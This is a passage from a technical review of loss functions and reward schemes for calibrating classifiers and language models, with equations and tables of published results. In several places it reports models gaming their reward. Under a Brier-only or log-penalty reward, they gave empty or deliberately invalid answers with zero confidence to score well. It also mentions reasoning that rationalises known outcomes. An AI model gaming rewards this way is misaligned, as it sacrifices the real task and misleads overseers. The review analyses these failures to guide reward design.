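Mukhoti and colleagues trained 11 combinations of network and dataset with each loss. Nine were image classifiers, with 45,000 training images each for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and 90,000 for Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes. The other two were text classifiers. One was a convolutional network that classified articles from 20 Newsgroups (15,098 for training). The other was a Tree-LSTM, which combines words following the sentence's grammar, and it classified the sentiment of film-review sentences from SST (6,920 for training). Neither text classifier was a transformer, and only their word vectors were pretrained.

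For each network, they chose the temperature that gave the lowest ECE on validation data. The table shows five of the combinations, with values in percent. ResNet is a common type of image network, and the number after the name is how many layers it has.

| Dataset and network | ECE, cross-entropy | ECE, Brier loss | ECE after scaling, cross-entropy | ECE after scaling, Brier loss | Test error, cross-entropy | Test error, Brier loss |
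|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-50 | 17.5 | 6.5 | 3.4 | 3.6 | 23.3 | 23.4 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-110 | 19.1 | 7.9 | 4.4 | 4.7 | 22.7 | 25.1 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 15.3 | 4.4 | 5.5 | 4.1 | 49.8 | 53.2 |
| 20 Newsgroups, convolutional | 17.9 | 13.6 | 2.4 | 3.2 | 26.7 | 27.1 |
| SST, Tree-LSTM | 7.4 | 9.0 | 2.6 | 2.8 | 12.9 | 12.9 |

Before rescaling, Brier loss had the lower ECE in 10 of the 11 combinations, with SST as the exception. After rescaling, cross-entropy had the lower ECE in seven. The remaining differences on the two text datasets are too small to mean much. SST has 1,821 test sentences, so chance alone typically moves measured accuracy by about 0.8 percentage points, while the two losses differ by 0.2 points in ECE. The tables give one figure per combination, so they don't show how much results vary between training runs.

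The ranking is different under log loss. After rescaling, the Brier-trained networks had the lower log loss in seven of the 11 combinations, including SST (0.38 against 0.41) but not 20 Newsgroups (0.93 against 0.88). Log loss measures discrimination as well as calibration, so training with Brier loss may have helped some networks separate easy cases from hard ones. But Mukhoti and colleagues chose the temperatures to minimise ECE, and choosing them to minimise log loss could change this ranking.

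Brier loss raised the test error in eight combinations, usually by less than 0.6 points. The largest increase was 3.4 points on Tiny-ImageNet, which has the most classes. This is consistent with Brier loss learning slowly at first when there are many classes, especially since training on Tiny-ImageNet lasted only 100 epochs, compared with 350 on CIFAR. Mukhoti and colleagues describe one learning-rate schedule per dataset, which may have been too slow for Brier loss. The number of classes can't fully explain the results, since two of the four CIFAR-100 networks made slightly fewer errors with Brier loss.

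The fitted temperatures may explain why text benefited less. For the image networks trained with Brier loss, the best temperature was between 0.9 and 1.2, so their logits were already about the right size. For the two text networks it was 2.3 and 2.5, so their logits were more than twice as large as they should have been. The optimiser may be the cause. The CIFAR networks used gradient descent with momentum, while the text networks used Adam and AdaGrad, which both adapt their step sizes and so cancel much of the slowdown from Brier loss. Mukhoti and colleagues did not test this, and the networks and data differed too. Developers usually fine-tune language models with Adam or a similar optimiser, so the text results may be the better guide for these models.

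Brier loss made networks better at distinguishing unfamiliar images from familiar ones in three of four comparisons by Mukhoti and colleagues. They tested two networks trained on CIFAR-10 and measured how often an unfamiliar image got a more uncertain prediction than a familiar one. For house numbers, replacing cross-entropy with Brier loss raised this figure from 62 to 95% in ResNet-110 but lowered it from 97 to 95% in a wider network. For CIFAR images with added noise, the figure rose from 78 to 84% in ResNet-110 and from 81 to 85% in the wider network. Temperature scaling did not reproduce these gains, changing the cross-entropy figures by less than 2.5 points.

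### Focal loss

Mukhoti and colleagues included Brier loss as a baseline for focal loss, the method they recommend. If p is the probability of the true class, focal loss is

$$-(1-p)^{\gamma}\log p,$$

where γ is a number that the developer chooses. With γ = 0 this is cross-entropy. A larger γ reduces the loss on examples that the model already classifies confidently. The gradient is the cross-entropy gradient multiplied by

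$$g(p) = (1-p)^{\gamma} - \gamma p(1-p)^{\gamma-1}\log p.$$

The table compares this factor with the one for binary Brier loss, 2p(1 − p).

| Probability of the true class | Focal loss, γ = 3 | Brier loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.11 | 0.02 |
| 0.25 | 1.01 | 0.38 |
| 0.50 | 0.38 | 0.50 |
| 0.90 | 0.004 | 0.18 |

Brier loss and focal loss both reduce the gradient on confident correct answers, focal loss much more so. On confident mistakes, focal loss keeps the full gradient, while the Brier loss gradient nearly vanishes. A model trained with focal loss can therefore still learn from a difficult message it gets badly wrong, but training also pushes it harder to fit wrong labels.

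Focal loss is not a proper scoring rule. If 95% of the messages in a group that the filter can't tell apart are safe, the expected focal loss with γ = 3 is lowest when the filter gives "safe" a probability of about 0.69. A filter that reached the lowest expected loss on new messages would therefore be underconfident. Mukhoti and colleagues acknowledge that the loss is not proper in general, and add that with one-hot labels its minimum is still at the label, but this is true only of individual training examples.

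This bias can offset the overconfidence that comes from overfitting. With γ = 3, the ECE before rescaling was 5.1% for ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100 and 8.7% on 20 Newsgroups, both lower than with Brier loss. On SST it was 16.1%, more than twice the cross-entropy figure, and the best temperature was 0.5, so the network was strongly underconfident. Rescaling reduced these three errors to 2.0%, 3.5% and 1.8%.

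A second version uses γ = 5 when the model gives the true class a probability below 0.2 and γ = 3 otherwise. Its ECE was 4.5% on CIFAR-100, 6.9% on 20 Newsgroups and 9.2% on SST. Intervals from random resamples of the test data mostly separated this version from the other methods, but not from Brier loss.

Ghosh, Schaaf and Gormley (2022), in *AdaFocal*, found that no single γ suits every level of confidence. When they trained ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10, γ = 4 gave the lowest overall calibration error. In the least confident bin, γ = 3 still left the network overconfident, while in a middle bin γ = 4 already made it underconfident. Their method gives each confidence bin b its own γ and updates it during training:

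$$\gamma_b \leftarrow \gamma_b \, e^{\lambda(\text{conf}_b - \text{acc}_b)}$$

Here $\text{conf}_b$ and $\text{acc}_b$ are the average confidence and accuracy in that bin on validation data, and λ sets the speed of the adjustment. γ rises when the model is overconfident and falls when it is underconfident. If γ falls below a threshold, the method switches to a loss that encourages confidence. Ghosh and colleagues report lower calibration error than with ordinary focal loss on four image datasets and 20 Newsgroups. The method needs labelled validation data throughout training, which a developer could also use to fit a temperature.

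### Brier loss in a fine-tuned transformer

Kim, Na and colleagues (2023), in *Bag of Tricks for In-Distribution Calibration of Pretrained Transformers*, tested Brier loss by fine-tuning RoBERTa-base, a pretrained text model with a little over 100 million parameters. They trained it for ten epochs using Adam with a learning rate of 0.00001. They used TREC, a dataset of questions of six types, and ran each experiment with five random seeds on either the whole training set or a tenth of it. They reported accuracy and ECE as percentages.

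| Dataset | Training examples | Accuracy, cross-entropy | Accuracy, Brier loss | ECE, cross-entropy | ECE, Brier loss | Log loss, cross-entropy | Log loss, Brier loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TREC | 4,900 | 97.4 | 97.0 | 2.4 | 1.8 | 0.15 | 0.12 |
| SST-2 | 7,000 | 94.4 | 94.5 | 4.1 | 3.0 | 0.26 | 0.17 |
| 20 Newsgroups | 9,100 | 86.0 | 86.1 | 9.5 | 7.1 | 0.68 | 0.58 |
| TREC | 490 | 94.0 | 93.2 | 4.1 | 2.7 | 0.25 | 0.27 |
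| SST-2 | 700 | 91.2 | 89.5 | 7.4 | 7.2 | 0.43 | 0.36 |
| 20 Newsgroups | 910 | 76.6 | 75.7 | 11.4 | 7.2 | 0.90 | 0.86 |

Training with Brier loss gave lower ECE in all six comparisons and lower log loss in five. With the full training sets, it reduced ECE by about a quarter and changed accuracy by less than half a point. With a tenth of the data, it reduced accuracy by 0.8 to 1.8 points. On SST-2, where a tenth of the data was 700 examples, it raised the error rate from 8.8% to 10.5% and hardly changed ECE. The TREC test set has only 500 questions, so the small differences in ECE there are weak evidence.

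The Brier-trained models were probably still overconfident. Overconfidence alone can raise ECE no higher than the error rate. With the full training sets, ECE on SST-2 and 20 Newsgroups was just over half the error rate for the Brier-trained models and about 70% of it for the models trained with cross-entropy. Brier loss therefore removed some of the excess confidence but left much of it, as one would expect if it delays the growth of the logits without stopping it.

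The training curves fit this account. When Kim and colleagues trained RoBERTa with cross-entropy on a tenth of the data, the test log loss fell and then rose. Weights near the output also grew larger than in models with stronger regularisation, although all the models used weight decay and dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training.

Adding a small reward for spreading probability over several classes lowered the ECE of the Brier-trained model in five of the six settings. It also recovered some of the accuracy lost by using Brier loss with small training sets. With 700 SST-2 sentences, for example, accuracy rose from 89.5 to 90.3% and the ECE fell from 7.2 to 5.7%.

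With the small training sets, averaging the predictions of separately trained cross-entropy models gave accuracies of 95.0, 91.4 and 78.1% on the three datasets, all higher than those of a single model trained with either loss, and ECEs of 2.9, 4.9 and 7.5%. Averaging two models doubles the compute needed for both training and classification, whereas Brier loss adds almost none.

Kim and colleagues conclude that losses which penalise confidence improve calibration but reduce accuracy. Their results support this much more strongly for the small training sets than for the full ones. They report no model with a fitted temperature, so the table doesn't show whether Brier loss has any benefit that rescaling a cross-entropy model would not.

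*Forecasting NCAA Basketball Outcomes with Deep Learning* (2025) reports a similar trade-off in a small transformer that predicts the winners of basketball games. Training with Brier loss improved the Brier score from 0.164 to 0.161 but lowered accuracy from 73.6% to 73.0%. Discrimination, measured as the chance that the model ranks a random win above a random loss, also fell, from 0.847 to 0.843. The better Brier score therefore probably came from calibration, though all of these differences are small.

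### Squared loss on logits

A larger set of experiments applies squared loss directly to the logits, with no softmax during training. *Evaluation of Neural Architectures Trained With Square Loss vs Cross-Entropy* covers 28 combinations of network and task, with five runs each. Squared loss matched or exceeded the accuracy of cross-entropy in 22 of the 28 combinations. Hui and Belkin took most settings from published cross-entropy models but raised the learning rate, and they rescaled the loss for tasks with 42 or more classes.

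For fine-tuned BERT, which has at most 340 million parameters, squared loss mostly brought tiny gains. Accuracy on 67,000 film-review examples was 94.0% with squared loss and 93.9% with cross-entropy. The two losses gave the same accuracy on QNLI (105,000 examples) and on the Quora questions (364,000). The only substantial difference was on MRPC (3,700 sentence pairs), where accuracy was 83.8% with squared loss and 82.1% with cross-entropy. Hui and Belkin leave calibration aside because, they argue, accurate classification matters more than probability estimates in many practical settings, but a moderator who has to act on the probability still needs a good estimate.

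Hu, Wang and colleagues did measure calibration. To avoid the low confidence that a softmax gives after this kind of training, they represent each of K classes by a vector $\mathbf{v}_k$ of length 1, with all the vectors as far apart as possible. The network learns to output the vector of the right class, and a linear formula turns its output $\mathbf{f}$ into a probability:

$$p_k = \frac{(K-1)\,\mathbf{f}\cdot\mathbf{v}_k + 1}{K}$$

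If the output matches a class vector exactly, that class gets a probability of 1 and the others get 0. Other outputs can give values below 0 or above 1.

On CIFAR-10, an 18-layer network had an ECE of 1.0% with squared loss and 2.8% with cross-entropy. On CIFAR-100, a 50-layer network had an ECE of 6.8% with squared loss and 9.4% with cross-entropy. Each figure is an average over five runs, and the differences are much larger than the variation between runs. Accuracy was about the same on CIFAR-10 and 0.9 points lower with squared loss on CIFAR-100. The cross-entropy figures were measured without temperature scaling. In Mukhoti and colleagues' experiments, temperature scaling reduced ResNet-50's ECE on CIFAR-10 from 4.4% to 1.4%, so it might have removed most of squared loss's advantage here.

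Hu and colleagues also give a theoretical reason to prefer squared loss. If a network's logit difference can't exceed C, cross-entropy training can't produce a probability above $e^C/(1+e^C)$, so some calibration error always remains. But with C = 8 the limit is 0.9997, and the resulting error is underconfidence near 0 and 1, whereas the usual problem is overconfidence.

Their calibration guarantee for squared loss is also weak for realistic inputs. It bounds the largest error in the estimated probability by a quantity that shrinks like $n^{-1/(4d-2)}$, where n is the number of training examples and d is the number of input dimensions. With only ten dimensions, halving the bound takes $2^{38}$ (about 275 billion) times as many examples.

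### Squentropy

Hui, Belkin and Wright (2023), in *Cut your Losses with Squentropy*, combine the two approaches. Their loss adds a squared penalty on the logits of the wrong classes to ordinary cross-entropy:

$$-\log p_y + \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{j\neq y} z_j^2$$

Training with cross-entropy alone can lower the loss by pushing the wrong classes' logits towards minus infinity. The penalty in the new loss holds these logits near zero, so only the right class's logit can keep growing. The new loss has no setting to tune, and in most cases the experiments used the same learning rate and other settings as for cross-entropy. The table gives the ECE of fine-tuned BERT, in percent, averaged over five runs. The last two rows are topic datasets with 5 and 20 classes.

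| Task | Squentropy | Cross-entropy | Squared loss on logits |
|---|---|---|---|
| MRPC | 7.9 | 13.1 | 14.0 |
| SST-2 | 7.0 | 6.7 | 19.8 |
| QNLI | 7.3 | 7.4 | 4.2 |
| QQP | 2.2 | 5.8 | 2.8 |
| Text, 5 classes | 12.4 | 14.9 | 46.7 |
| Text, 20 classes | 10.5 | 16.2 | 69.2 |

Squentropy had a lower ECE than cross-entropy on five of the six tasks, and its accuracy was 0.1 to 1.9 points higher on all six. Across all 32 tasks in the study, which also covers speech and images, it had the lowest ECE of the three losses on 26. In a separate test on 121 mostly small tabular datasets, it had a lower ECE than cross-entropy on 83. The SST-2 row is hard to interpret because both squentropy and cross-entropy have an ECE above their error rate, which overconfidence alone can't produce.

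The large errors in the last column come mainly from the softmax, which, with 20 classes, turns even a perfect fit into a confidence of only 12.5%. The model was right 80.8% of the time, so a gap of about 68 points was almost certain. A temperature of about 0.23 would raise the 12.5% to 80.8%, but Hui and colleagues did not rescale any of the models, so the column doesn't show how informative the raw outputs were.

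The penalty also makes squentropy an improper scoring rule. With two classes, if 95% of a group of messages are safe, the expected loss is lowest when the classifier gives "safe" a probability of about 0.81. This is closer to 0.95 than the probability that minimises focal loss with γ = 3, but squentropy still improves calibration partly by favouring underconfidence. That could become a disadvantage on a large, clean dataset that leaves little overfitting to offset.

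### Heads and probes on frozen models

Developers can also leave a large model unchanged and train only a small classifier on its hidden states. In *Calibrating LLM Judges*, Radharapu, Saxena and colleagues (2025) trained such classifiers with Brier loss for language models that judge which of two answers is better. They tested eight judges with 8 to 109 billion parameters. After a judge has written its reasoning and verdict, a linear probe uses the last token's hidden state to estimate the probability that the verdict is right. The data consisted of 12,700 answer pairs with a correct solution and 10,200 with a human preference, and they averaged the results over three train-test splits.

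For a Llama judge with 70 billion parameters, the probe had an ECE of 2.5% on the pairs with a correct solution, compared with 13.1% for the judge's own stated confidence and 20.8% for agreement among ten sampled verdicts. The probe learned from labelled verdicts and the two alternatives did not, so these figures don't isolate the effect of Brier loss. Fitting a correction to the stated confidence with the same labels might have narrowed the gap.

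Radharapu and colleagues also trained the probe with binary cross-entropy and with focal loss, and found that Brier loss at a middle layer gave the best calibration. This is direct evidence for Brier loss on large language models, but only for a probe. A probe has one weight for each number in the hidden state, typically several thousand, and leaves the hidden state itself unchanged. Fine-tuning also changes how the model computes the hidden state, which gives the model many more ways to memorise its training labels.

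The probes did less well on some new data. On 620 pairs from JudgeBench, a set of difficult questions, the 70-billion-parameter judge's probe had an ECE of 7.7%, still better than the 14.5% for stated confidence. On RewardBench, where the judges were more accurate, stated confidence had the lower ECE, at 4.5% compared with 6.7% for the probe. For a fine-tuned judge with 8 billion parameters, the RewardBench figures were 0.7% for stated confidence and 19.0% for the probe. Radharapu and colleagues describe the probes as conservative and suggest that this may suit safety-critical uses. But a probe trained on harder questions may overestimate the error rate on easy ones, and a filter with that fault would send many harmless messages to human reviewers.

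In 2026, *Choosing Training-Time Calibration Objectives for Frozen Foundation-Model Features* compared losses for training linear heads across 15 combinations of dataset and image model, with temperature scaling as a reference. No loss was best in every combination. With CLIP, a model trained to match images and captions, any improvement came from directly penalising the gap between confidence and accuracy. With DINOv2, which learns from images without labels, the calibration losses offered little reliable gain over temperature scaling. Convolutional networks trained on similar images did best with losses that reweight examples by confidence or margin. The experiments used only image models, so the pattern may not hold for the hidden states of language models.

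No published study seems to have fine-tuned a text classifier with billions of parameters once with Brier loss and once with cross-entropy, then fitted a temperature to each version. The closest evidence for a 7-billion-parameter message filter comes from experiments on RoBERTa, which is roughly 60 times smaller.

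## Brier scores for training models to state their confidence

A chat model that answers in free text has no fixed list of classes to spread its probability over, but it can write a number after its answer, such as "Confidence: 80%". Developers can also use the Brier score to train the model to state this number. If the model states a confidence of c, the penalty is (c − y)², where y is 1 if its answer is right and 0 if it is wrong.

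Nobody knows the true chance that a particular answer is right, so a model can't be trained to copy it. Some earlier methods made up a target, such as how often repeated answers to the same question agreed. A proper score doesn't need one, because it compares the stated confidence only with whether the answer was right, and its expected value is lowest when the model states the true chance.

### ConfTuner and the tokenized Brier score

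To write a number, a model has to pick a token, and gradients can't pass through that choice. Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *ConfTuner*, get around this by scoring every number the model could have written. The model first answers a question. At the position of the confidence, the method takes the logits of the tokens 0 to N and applies the softmax to them alone, which gives the probabilities $q_0, \ldots, q_N$. Token i stands for a confidence of i/N, and the loss is

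$$L_{\text{conf}} = q_0\,(0-y)^2 + q_1\,(1/N-y)^2 + \cdots + q_N\,(1-y)^2.$$

The loss is the average squared error of the confidences the model might write, weighted by the probability of writing each one. Suppose the model would write "90" with probability 0.9 and "20" with probability 0.1. If its answer is wrong, the loss is 0.9 × 0.81 + 0.1 × 0.04 = 0.733. If its answer is right, the loss is 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.64 = 0.073.

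Now let p be the chance that the answer is right. By the same algebra as for the ordinary Brier score, the expected loss is

$$\sum_{i=0}^{N} q_i \left[\left(\frac{i}{N} - p\right)^2 + p(1-p)\right].$$

The brackets do not depend on the probabilities $q_i$, so the expected loss is linear in them. It is a weighted average of the brackets, which is lowest when all the weight is on the smallest one. The best policy therefore puts all its probability on the token nearest to p. If p is 0.667 and N is 100, the model should always write 67.

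A linear loss is harmful when a forecaster reports a probability directly, because it pushes the forecast to 0 or 1. Here it pushes the model towards a single token, which can still represent an intermediate confidence because every level of confidence has its own token.

The softmax over the confidence tokens is therefore not meant to be calibrated. A probability of 0.99 on the token "70" means that the model will almost certainly write "70", while the chance that its answer is right should be 70%. Spreading the probability over several tokens increases the expected loss. If p is 0.7, a model that writes "100" 70% of the time and "0" otherwise has the right average confidence, but its expected loss is 0.42, compared with 0.21 for always writing "70".

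These results concern the expected loss. A model that memorises its training questions can bring the training loss to zero by writing 100 after each right answer and 0 after each wrong one. ConfTuner probably limits this memorisation by training on only about 2,000 questions, for two or three passes, using LoRA with a rank of 8.

Li and colleagues trained three models on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several Wikipedia articles. They also tested the models on four other datasets. The table gives the ECE in percent.

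| Model | HotpotQA, before | HotpotQA, after | Average of five datasets, before | Average of five datasets, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 48.0 | 4.1 | 27.7 | 10.8 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 63.1 | 42.1 | 37.8 | 28.7 |
| Ministral, 8 billion | 67.7 | 10.3 | 43.9 | 18.8 |

The loss does not reward right answers, but training on it changes weights that the model also uses to produce answers. Llama's accuracy fell on all five datasets, by 0.4 to 4.4 percentage points. Li and colleagues call the accuracies comparable, which is fair for most of the datasets but understates the largest drop.

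The ConfTuner paper also compared the trained Llama with an untrained method that asks the model whether its answer is true and uses the probability of the token "true" as the confidence. This method had an average ECE of 34.3%, far worse than ConfTuner's 10.8%. But its AUROC, the chance that a random right answer gets a higher confidence than a random wrong one, was 0.669, almost the same as ConfTuner's 0.674. Most of ConfTuner's advantage was therefore in the scale of the confidences, and correcting the untrained method's confidences with a function fitted on the same 2,000 questions might have achieved much of it.

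### A reward for correctness and confidence together

ConfTuner trains only the model's stated confidence. Reasoning models, which write out their steps before answering, are usually trained by reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. This reward is the same for a lucky guess as for a well-founded answer, and it does not discourage high confidence in a wrong answer.

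Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, subtract the squared error of the stated confidence from this reward. Their method is called RLCR, for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards:

$$R = y - (c - y)^2$$

A right answer with a confidence of 0.8 receives a reward of 0.96, and a wrong answer with the same confidence receives −0.64. A wrong answer with a confidence of zero receives 0. This raises a concern that the model might deliberately give wrong answers with zero confidence, since it would be perfectly calibrated about them.

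The expected reward shows that this doesn't pay. For an answer with a chance p of being right,

$$\mathbb{E}[R] = p - (c-p)^2 - p(1-p) = p^2 - (c-p)^2.$$

The expected reward is highest at c = p, where it equals p². This rises with p, so the model gets the most reward on average by choosing the answer most likely to be right and stating the true chance that it is right. If one answer has a 60% chance of being right and another has 30%, the average reward for stating the true chance is 0.36 for the first and 0.09 for the second.

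The correctness term is essential. Without it, the expected reward for honest confidence is −p(1 − p), which is −0.24 for an answer with a 60% chance of being correct and 0 for an answer that is certainly wrong. When Damani and colleagues trained a model on the Brier reward alone, it learned to give empty or trivial answers with zero confidence. Its accuracy was 0%, but its ECE and Brier score were both 0, the best possible value for each.

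The correctness term also needs enough weight. If a right answer earned only 0.5 before the penalty, a model that honestly stated its chance p of being right would get an expected reward of p² − 0.5p, which is negative for every p between 0 and 0.5. The model would do better to give a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence, for a reward of 0, than to give an answer that has a 40% chance of being right.

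### Why a log penalty can reward wrong answers

With a log penalty in place of the squared error, the expected reward for honest confidence is

$$p + p\log p + (1-p)\log(1-p).$$

The slope of the expected reward is 1 + log(p/(1 − p)), which is negative when p is below 1/(1 + e), or about 0.27. In that range, a model gets a higher expected reward by choosing an answer that is less likely to be correct.

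| Chance that the answer is right | Expected reward, squared error | Expected reward, log penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.10 | 0.01 | −0.23 |
| 0.27 | 0.07 | −0.31 |
| 0.50 | 0.25 | −0.19 |
| 0.65 | 0.42 | 0.00 |
| 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.57 |

The problem extends well beyond 0.27 if the model can always produce an answer that is certainly wrong. Such an answer earns 0, which is better than the expected reward for an honest attempt with a chance of being correct below about 0.65. Giving correctness a weight of 3 lowers the turning point from 0.27 to 0.05, but no finite weight removes it, because the log penalty has no upper limit.

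Damani and colleagues confirmed this in a small prediction game. The model saw up to five draws from an unknown distribution over five options and had to predict the next draw, but it could also give an invalid answer. With the squared error, it predicted 34.4% of the draws correctly and had an ECE of 2%. With the log penalty, it gave the invalid answer with zero confidence almost every time, and its accuracy was zero.

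The same collapse did not happen on HotpotQA. The model trained with the log penalty had an accuracy of 59.5% and an ECE of 7%, compared with 62.1% and 3% for the model trained with the squared error. Whether a model learns to exploit the flaw in the log reward depends on the task, and Damani and colleagues suspect that it also depends on model size.

### RLCR compared with a plain correctness reward

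In the main experiments, Damani and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on either 20,000 HotpotQA questions or 15,000 mathematics problems. They removed one or both of the relevant paragraphs from two thirds of the HotpotQA questions, so that the model would often have reason to be unsure. The model writes its reasoning, its answer, an analysis of what might be wrong, and then its confidence. The table compares results, in percent, for RLCR and the plain correctness reward.

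| Model and training data | Test data | Accuracy, plain reward | Accuracy, RLCR | ECE, plain reward | ECE, RLCR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, HotpotQA | HotpotQA | 63.0 | 62.1 | 37 | 3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, HotpotQA | six other datasets | 53.9 | 56.2 | 46 | 21 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, mathematics | mathematics | 72.9 | 72.7 | 26 | 10 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, mathematics | five other datasets | 52.5 | 50.9 | 49 | 25 |
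| OLMo-2-7B, HotpotQA | HotpotQA | 61.7 | 61.3 | 38 | 9 |
| Qwen3-8B, HotpotQA | HotpotQA | 62.7 | 61.8 | 36 | 23 |

RLCR lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point on data like the training data, and it reduced the ECE in every row. With the plain reward, the ECE was always close to the error rate, so these models stated nearly 100% confidence in almost every answer. However, they had never learned to state a confidence, and Damani and colleagues got one by adding a sentence that asked for it.

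A separate classifier is a stronger comparison. Damani and colleagues fine-tuned a second 7-billion-parameter model to predict whether the plain-reward model's answers were right, once with cross-entropy and once with the Brier score. On HotpotQA, the classifier's ECE was 7% with cross-entropy and 9% with the Brier score, compared with 3% for RLCR. On mathematics, it was 10% with either loss, the same as RLCR's.

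These classifiers also allow a direct comparison of cross-entropy and the Brier score as training losses for a large language model, though without temperature scaling. Neither loss was consistently better. On unfamiliar datasets, cross-entropy gave a lower ECE than the Brier score after training on HotpotQA (24% against 33%) but a higher one after training on mathematics (33% against 27%).

Calibration from RLCR transfers unevenly to new subjects. In *TTCL*, Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026) used RLCR to train the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 on mathematics. The model was well calibrated on other mathematics problems, but its ECE was 73% on a set of factual questions. They then trained it further on those questions without labels, using the share of sampled answers that agreed as the target for its confidence. This reduced the ECE to 29%, which is still too high to rely on the model's stated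 confidence.

### A log score with fixed answers

Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues (2025), in *Rewarding Doubt*, use the log score without any reward for correctness:

$$R = \begin{cases} \log c & \text{if the answer is right} \\ \log(1-c) & \text{if it is wrong} \end{cases}$$

Despite the argument above, this doesn't encourage deliberately wrong answers, because the model generates its answer first and training treats that answer as part of the input. Only the confidence tokens receive the reward. The chance p is therefore fixed, and the model can only choose c, for which the best value is p. The method also limits c to between 0.001 and 0.999, so one confident mistake can't produce an infinite penalty.

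Training Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters on TriviaQA, with confidences from 0 to 10, lowered the ECE from 34.6% to 2.3% and raised the AUROC from 0.59 to 0.86, while accuracy stayed at 63.1%. A small network trained on the model's hidden states had a lower ECE (1.9%) but also a lower AUROC (0.82). On medical exam questions, which were not in the training data, the ECE fell from 44.8% to 11.5%. On common-sense questions, it rose slightly, from 28.2% to 29.3%.

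With so few levels, the log score and squared error lead to different reports near certainty. Under squared error, a model should write 10 instead of 9 once its chance of being right passes 95%. Under the log score with these limits, the threshold is about 97.8%, because a wrong answer at level 10 has a penalty of 6.9. ConfTuner's rule of choosing the nearest token depends on the symmetry of squared error.

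Fixing the answer also makes a pure Brier reward usable. Damani and colleagues started from the plain-reward model and applied a pure Brier reward only to the analysis and the confidence. Accuracy on HotpotQA was 62.0% and the ECE was 8%, but the AUROC was only 0.53, compared with 0.69 for RLCR. The model had learned roughly how often it was right overall, but little about which answers were wrong. Bani-Harouni and colleagues got much better discrimination with fixed answers, so the starting model or the task may explain the low AUROC.

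### A Brier reward that damaged calibration

A proper score guarantees only that stating the true probability earns the best score on average, and training may not produce a model that does so. *Verifiable Rewards for Calibrated Probabilistic Forecasting* (Singh, Reddy and Chopra, June 2026) describes a case in which a Brier reward made calibration worse. The model states the probability, at any point in an American football game, that the team with the ball will win. The betting market provides a good independent estimate of that probability. The model's forecast is the probability itself, with no separate answer that could be right or wrong.

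They attribute the damage to two causes. One is noise, since each game has only one result and each update pulls the forecasts towards it. Suppose the team's true chance of winning is 70%, and one forecast is 0.7 and another is 0.6. The better forecast's reward is 0.07 higher if the team wins and 0.13 lower if it loses. On average it is only 0.01 higher, while the difference has a standard deviation of about 0.09. It would take about 84 independent outcomes for the noise in the average to shrink to the size of the advantage. All the plays of a game share its result, so even a long game provides only one independent outcome.

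The other cause is that when the model reasons in words before it forecasts, the reward for the final number also changes the probabilities of all the words before it. Singh and colleagues found that this made the reasoning incoherent. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*, a survey by Xu et al. (2026), describes a similar risk, that rewards based on a single outcome may teach a model to produce reasons that explain the known result.

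Singh and colleagues address both causes. They replace the single result with the share of past games that the team with the ball won from a similar situation. If that share is 0.68, a forecast of 0.7 always gets a higher reward than one of 0.6. They also avoid training on the reasoning, either by having the model forecast without reasoning first or by excluding the reasoning tokens from the gradient update.

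With direct forecasts, a 7-billion-parameter model became as well calibrated as the betting market and better calibrated than a much stronger general model that had no special training. But its Brier score only matched those of the general model and a simple table-based estimate, so the smaller model may have learned little beyond the historical win rates in its reward.

Training on single outcomes does not always cause this failure. *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (2025) describes a forecaster trained on 100,000 past questions about world events, each with one true-or-false result. An average of seven training runs had a Brier score of 0.190, significantly better than much larger models of the time. The forecaster may have avoided the failure because its questions were more varied than plays from football games, because the training included safeguards for stability,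 or because averaging seven runs removed some of the noise.

### Separate signals for the answer and the confidence

The proof for RLCR shows that accuracy and calibration are compatible at the optimum, but they can still conflict during training. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) reports that in overconfident models, the gradient that increases accuracy points partly against the gradient that reduces calibration error. Its method rewards the reasoning and the confidence separately, so that a correct answer is not penalised for a badly chosen confidence score.

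Fan, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Verbalized Confidence*, also object to writing the confidence as text. If the written number varies at random around its average, its variance adds to the expected squared error. In practice, models use only a handful of numbers, and often give right and wrong answers the same one. Reinforcement learning also adds noise to training, because it has to sample numbers, score them and infer from many samples which are better.

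Fan and colleagues instead reserve two tokens, H and L, and take the softmax over the pair as the confidence, as a message filter can with "safe" and "unsafe". This probability is meant to be calibrated, unlike the softmax over ConfTuner's number tokens. They train it with squared error, so its gradient has the same form as for a two-class filter with Brier loss. The target mixes the outcome of the answer with the average accuracy of several answers to the same question, which reduces noise much as the historical win rates did. They report better accuracy and calibration on mathematics and programming than with the written-confidence methods they tested.

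### The cost in time and tokens

A classifier's softmax gives its prediction and its confidence in the same pass through the model. A written confidence needs another pass for every token. On HotpotQA, the RLCR model wrote an average of 249 tokens per question, compared with 92 for the plain-reward model. Most of the extra text was the analysis of possible errors. When Damani and colleagues told the RLCR model to skip this analysis, the average fell to 113 tokens. Accuracy was then 61.7%, and ECE was 9% instead of 3%.

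With ConfTuner and Rewarding Doubt, the model states its confidence as a number alone, which adds only a few tokens to each answer. Sampling ten answers and measuring their agreement takes about ten times as much generation. For a message filter that gives one-word answers, a few more tokens might be acceptable, but an analysis of well over 100 tokens would take up most of the response time.

The methods differ more in how much compute training takes. ConfTuner took four minutes on four graphics processors, and Rewarding Doubt took seven days on one of the same type. RLCR generated 32 responses to every training question. ConfTuner trains faster partly because its training set is small and partly because it computes the loss over all the confidence tokens at once instead of sampling them.

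A written confidence score is also coarser than a softmax probability. On a scale from 0 to 10, answers with a 97% and a 99.9% chance of being right can get the same score, although the first group is wrong 30 times as often. A filter that handles millions of messages may need a threshold between 97% and 99.9%, which a softmax can provide if its probabilities are accurate in that range.

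## Temperature scaling and other corrections compared with Brier loss

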